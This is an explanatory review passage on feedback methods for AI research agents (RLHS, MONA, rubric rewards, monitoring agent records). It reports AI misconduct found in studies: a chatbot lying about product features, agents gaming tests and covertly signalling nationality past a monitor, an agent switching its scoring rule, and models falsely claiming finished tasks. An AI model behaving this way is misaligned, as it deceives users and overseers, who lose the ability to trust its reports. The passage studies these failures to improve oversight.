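The way the AI ideas were selected may also have contributed. Claude picked its proposals by judging which were more likely to get into a conference, and selecting ideas for how good they look tends to favor overrated ones. The effect was probably small here, because Claude's comparisons matched the reviewers' verdicts only 53% of the time. Training a model on reviewers' approval would select much more strongly for ideas that look good.

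For individual ideas, the overall scores before and after were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers have no foresight, because noise in either set of scores hides a real relationship. If $k$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between ideas, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{k_{\text{before}} \times k_{\text{after}}}$$

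If $k_{\text{before}}$ were 0.3 and $k_{\text{after}}$ were 0.5 (invented values), a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.19. With about 20 ideas in each group, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 0.2. Reviewers may therefore have moderate foresight that a study of this size can't detect. Averaging more reviews would make it easier to detect.

Trying ideas out is also expensive. Each project cost about $2,700 in pay ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), roughly a hundred times the $25 a reviewer earned for rating an idea on paper.

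### Advice rated after its simulated consequences

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback after simulating what happens when someone takes a model's advice. This is much cheaper than having people carry out the advice. In the main test, a shopping chatbot had access to the features of three products, but the customer did not.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it, for $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't specified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C. The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit as

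$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores $1438/1860 \approx 0.77$.

During training, a language model played the customer, talking to two chatbots and choosing the one whose service it preferred. In ordinary training, it chose right after the conversations. In hindsight training, it chose after deciding what to buy and finding out whether the product had the required feature. With a small Llama 2 model as the chatbot, ordinary training brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. Hindsight training produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a positive average benefit (0.18).

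The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
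|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction at the second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped its customers and one that, on average, left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The exact figures might differ in a real shop, because the participants weren't spending their own money and the chatbot's answers were written in advance, but the large gap in the second ratings is still convincing.

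Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. A customer who rates the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more optimistic by lying. The chatbot can't influence a simulation that never receives the conversation. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, the average benefit still reached 0.12. But their argument addresses only the incentive to mislead. If the simulation is wrong about which advice works, training will still favor bad advice, even if the chatbot gives it honestly.

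In the shop, the simulation only had to look up a feature in a table. Simulating a research plan would require predicting the results of experiments nobody has run, which is again a hard forecasting problem. The researchers expect long, multi-stage processes to need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

The simulated customer's hindsight also covered only the product it bought, so training did little to discourage the chatbot from hiding a better option. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning another for $770 that also had them. A laboratory similarly doesn't learn how the proposals it turns down would have turned out.

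Hindsight that ends too early misses harms that appear later. Suppose the benefit at each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as at the step before. By the paper's formula, looking $N$ steps ahead can leave out up to a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total value at stake. Ten steps of hindsight can therefore miss up to about 31% when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% when $\gamma = 0.99$, where the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

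### Approving each step without waiting for the result

Feedback on results works only if the results are measured honestly, and an AI agent on a long task may be able to influence the measurement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) demonstrated this with a programming agent that wrote tests for a task and then code to pass them. The agent was rewarded for correct tests and again for code that passed, but the tests didn't have to be thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

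They call this multi-step reward hacking, because neither step would pay off without the other. Their remedy is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA, which works like this:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing the tests.
2. An overseer judges how useful that step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training reinforces the step according to that judgment and any immediate reward, and ignores all later rewards.
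4. The agent takes the next step, and the process repeats.

At step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA therefore maximize different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $r^I$ the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. (The ordinary version may also give later rewards less weight.)

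Suppose correct tests earn a reward of 0.9 whether thorough or trivial, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA credits the step with 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easy. An overseer who also valued thoroughness could reward it directly.

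Both methods used the same rewards in the experiment. The MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

The same thing happened with loan applications. An agent rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. The MONA agent performed about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

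MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that just looks up the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. An agent can also win approval by making a poor step sound promising.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. The usual example is move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

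An agent trained with MONA can plan ahead only as well as its overseer's approval guides it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated world by adding errors to the approval. When the errors were large, the agent did well only if training also counted some later rewards, but counting rewards from further ahead made reward hacking more likely. If the overseers were like the reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, a research agent would learn to propose exciting plans with little regard for feasibility. A developer can improve the approval by giving overseers more time or by commissioning a research team to judge each step. But Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on the results of a step. When they approved each rewritten loan application according to the decision that a separate, fixed model then made, the agent went back to covertly signalling nationality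 through the application's tone.

In *RLHS*, feedback on results made the model more honest. The shopping chatbot in that study couldn't change whether a TV had 8K resolution, while the loan agent could influence the later decision through its wording, which may explain why the two findings seem to contradict each other. Feedback on results is safer when the model has no control over how those results are measured, and a research agent that designs its own experiments has a lot of that control.

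### Grading plans against a rubric

Overseers may judge plans better if they have criteria to check them against. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract such criteria from published papers. For each one, the model wrote down the problem that the paper addressed and a rubric, a list of features that a good plan should have. Another model cut each list to ten items. One problem was to design a system that improves the instructions AI models receive for using software tools. Some items in its rubric repeated requirements from the problem, such as full automation, while others came only from the paper, such as deciding when to stop revising.

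The model in training saw the problem but not the rubric. A fixed copy of the same model used the rubric to grade its plans. A plan passed a rubric item only if it satisfied the item and the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general rules, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The main part of the reward was the share of items passed, so a plan that passed seven of the ten scored 0.7 on that part.

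Plans soon became much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every item and AI judges tend to prefer length. The researchers let the model reason at any length but penalized final plans that exceeded a strict length limit.

Machine learning experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the problems. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. This is good evidence that the training produced plans that experts like, but it doesn't establish that the plans work better, because the experts also judged them on paper. A sound plan that solves the problem another way may also lose points under a rubric based on one paper, much as correct details can look like errors when a caption is compared with a single reference.

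### Reviewing long research tasks

When an AI agent also carries out the research, reviewers have results to look at, but they also have far more work to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. If so, a fall in the number of errors found can overstate the improvement, as an invented example shows. Suppose a batch of reports contains 80 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers find 11 and miss 19. The number they find has fallen by 85%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 27%, and 18 of the 19 they still miss are subtle.

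Combining many studies doesn't necessarily help. If ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may share them too.

This is an argument about incentives that Bowkis and colleagues didn't test experimentally. The current model failures they list, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts, are necessarily ones that somebody caught. Si and colleagues' results support part of the argument, since expert reviewers overlooked weaknesses that became obvious once someone ran the experiments.

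One practical response is to link each claim about finished work to a record of what the agent did. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to count only exact matches as correct but switches to counting answers with a similar meaning. Its reported score then measures something different, and a user who reads only the final report may never find out.

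Their method uses an ordinary program to split the agent's record into numbered pieces of evidence and group them by activity, so that a request, the agent's actions and its reply appear together. A language model acting as a monitor reads the result and lists the decisions the user should verify, with the evidence for each. The user can then check a few decisions instead of reading the whole record.

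To test monitors, Sun and colleagues made 500 software changes that altered documented behavior but still passed the existing tests. They also removed requirements from task descriptions and collected 100 real programming sessions, cutting each off before the user gave feedback on the agent's work. Across eight models, the organized evidence usually helped monitors identify the important decisions and find the evidence for them. The tests did not measure whether people who read the monitors' reports made better judgments.

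Such monitoring also depends on records that people and monitors can interpret. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews. It concludes that current oversight methods largely work but rely on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

A user with a complete record can confirm that the agent changed the scoring rule, but still has to decide whether the change was reasonable. The programming sessions are also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter, because their answer key comes from users' feedback. If a user never noticed a harmful decision, a monitor would get no credit for finding it.
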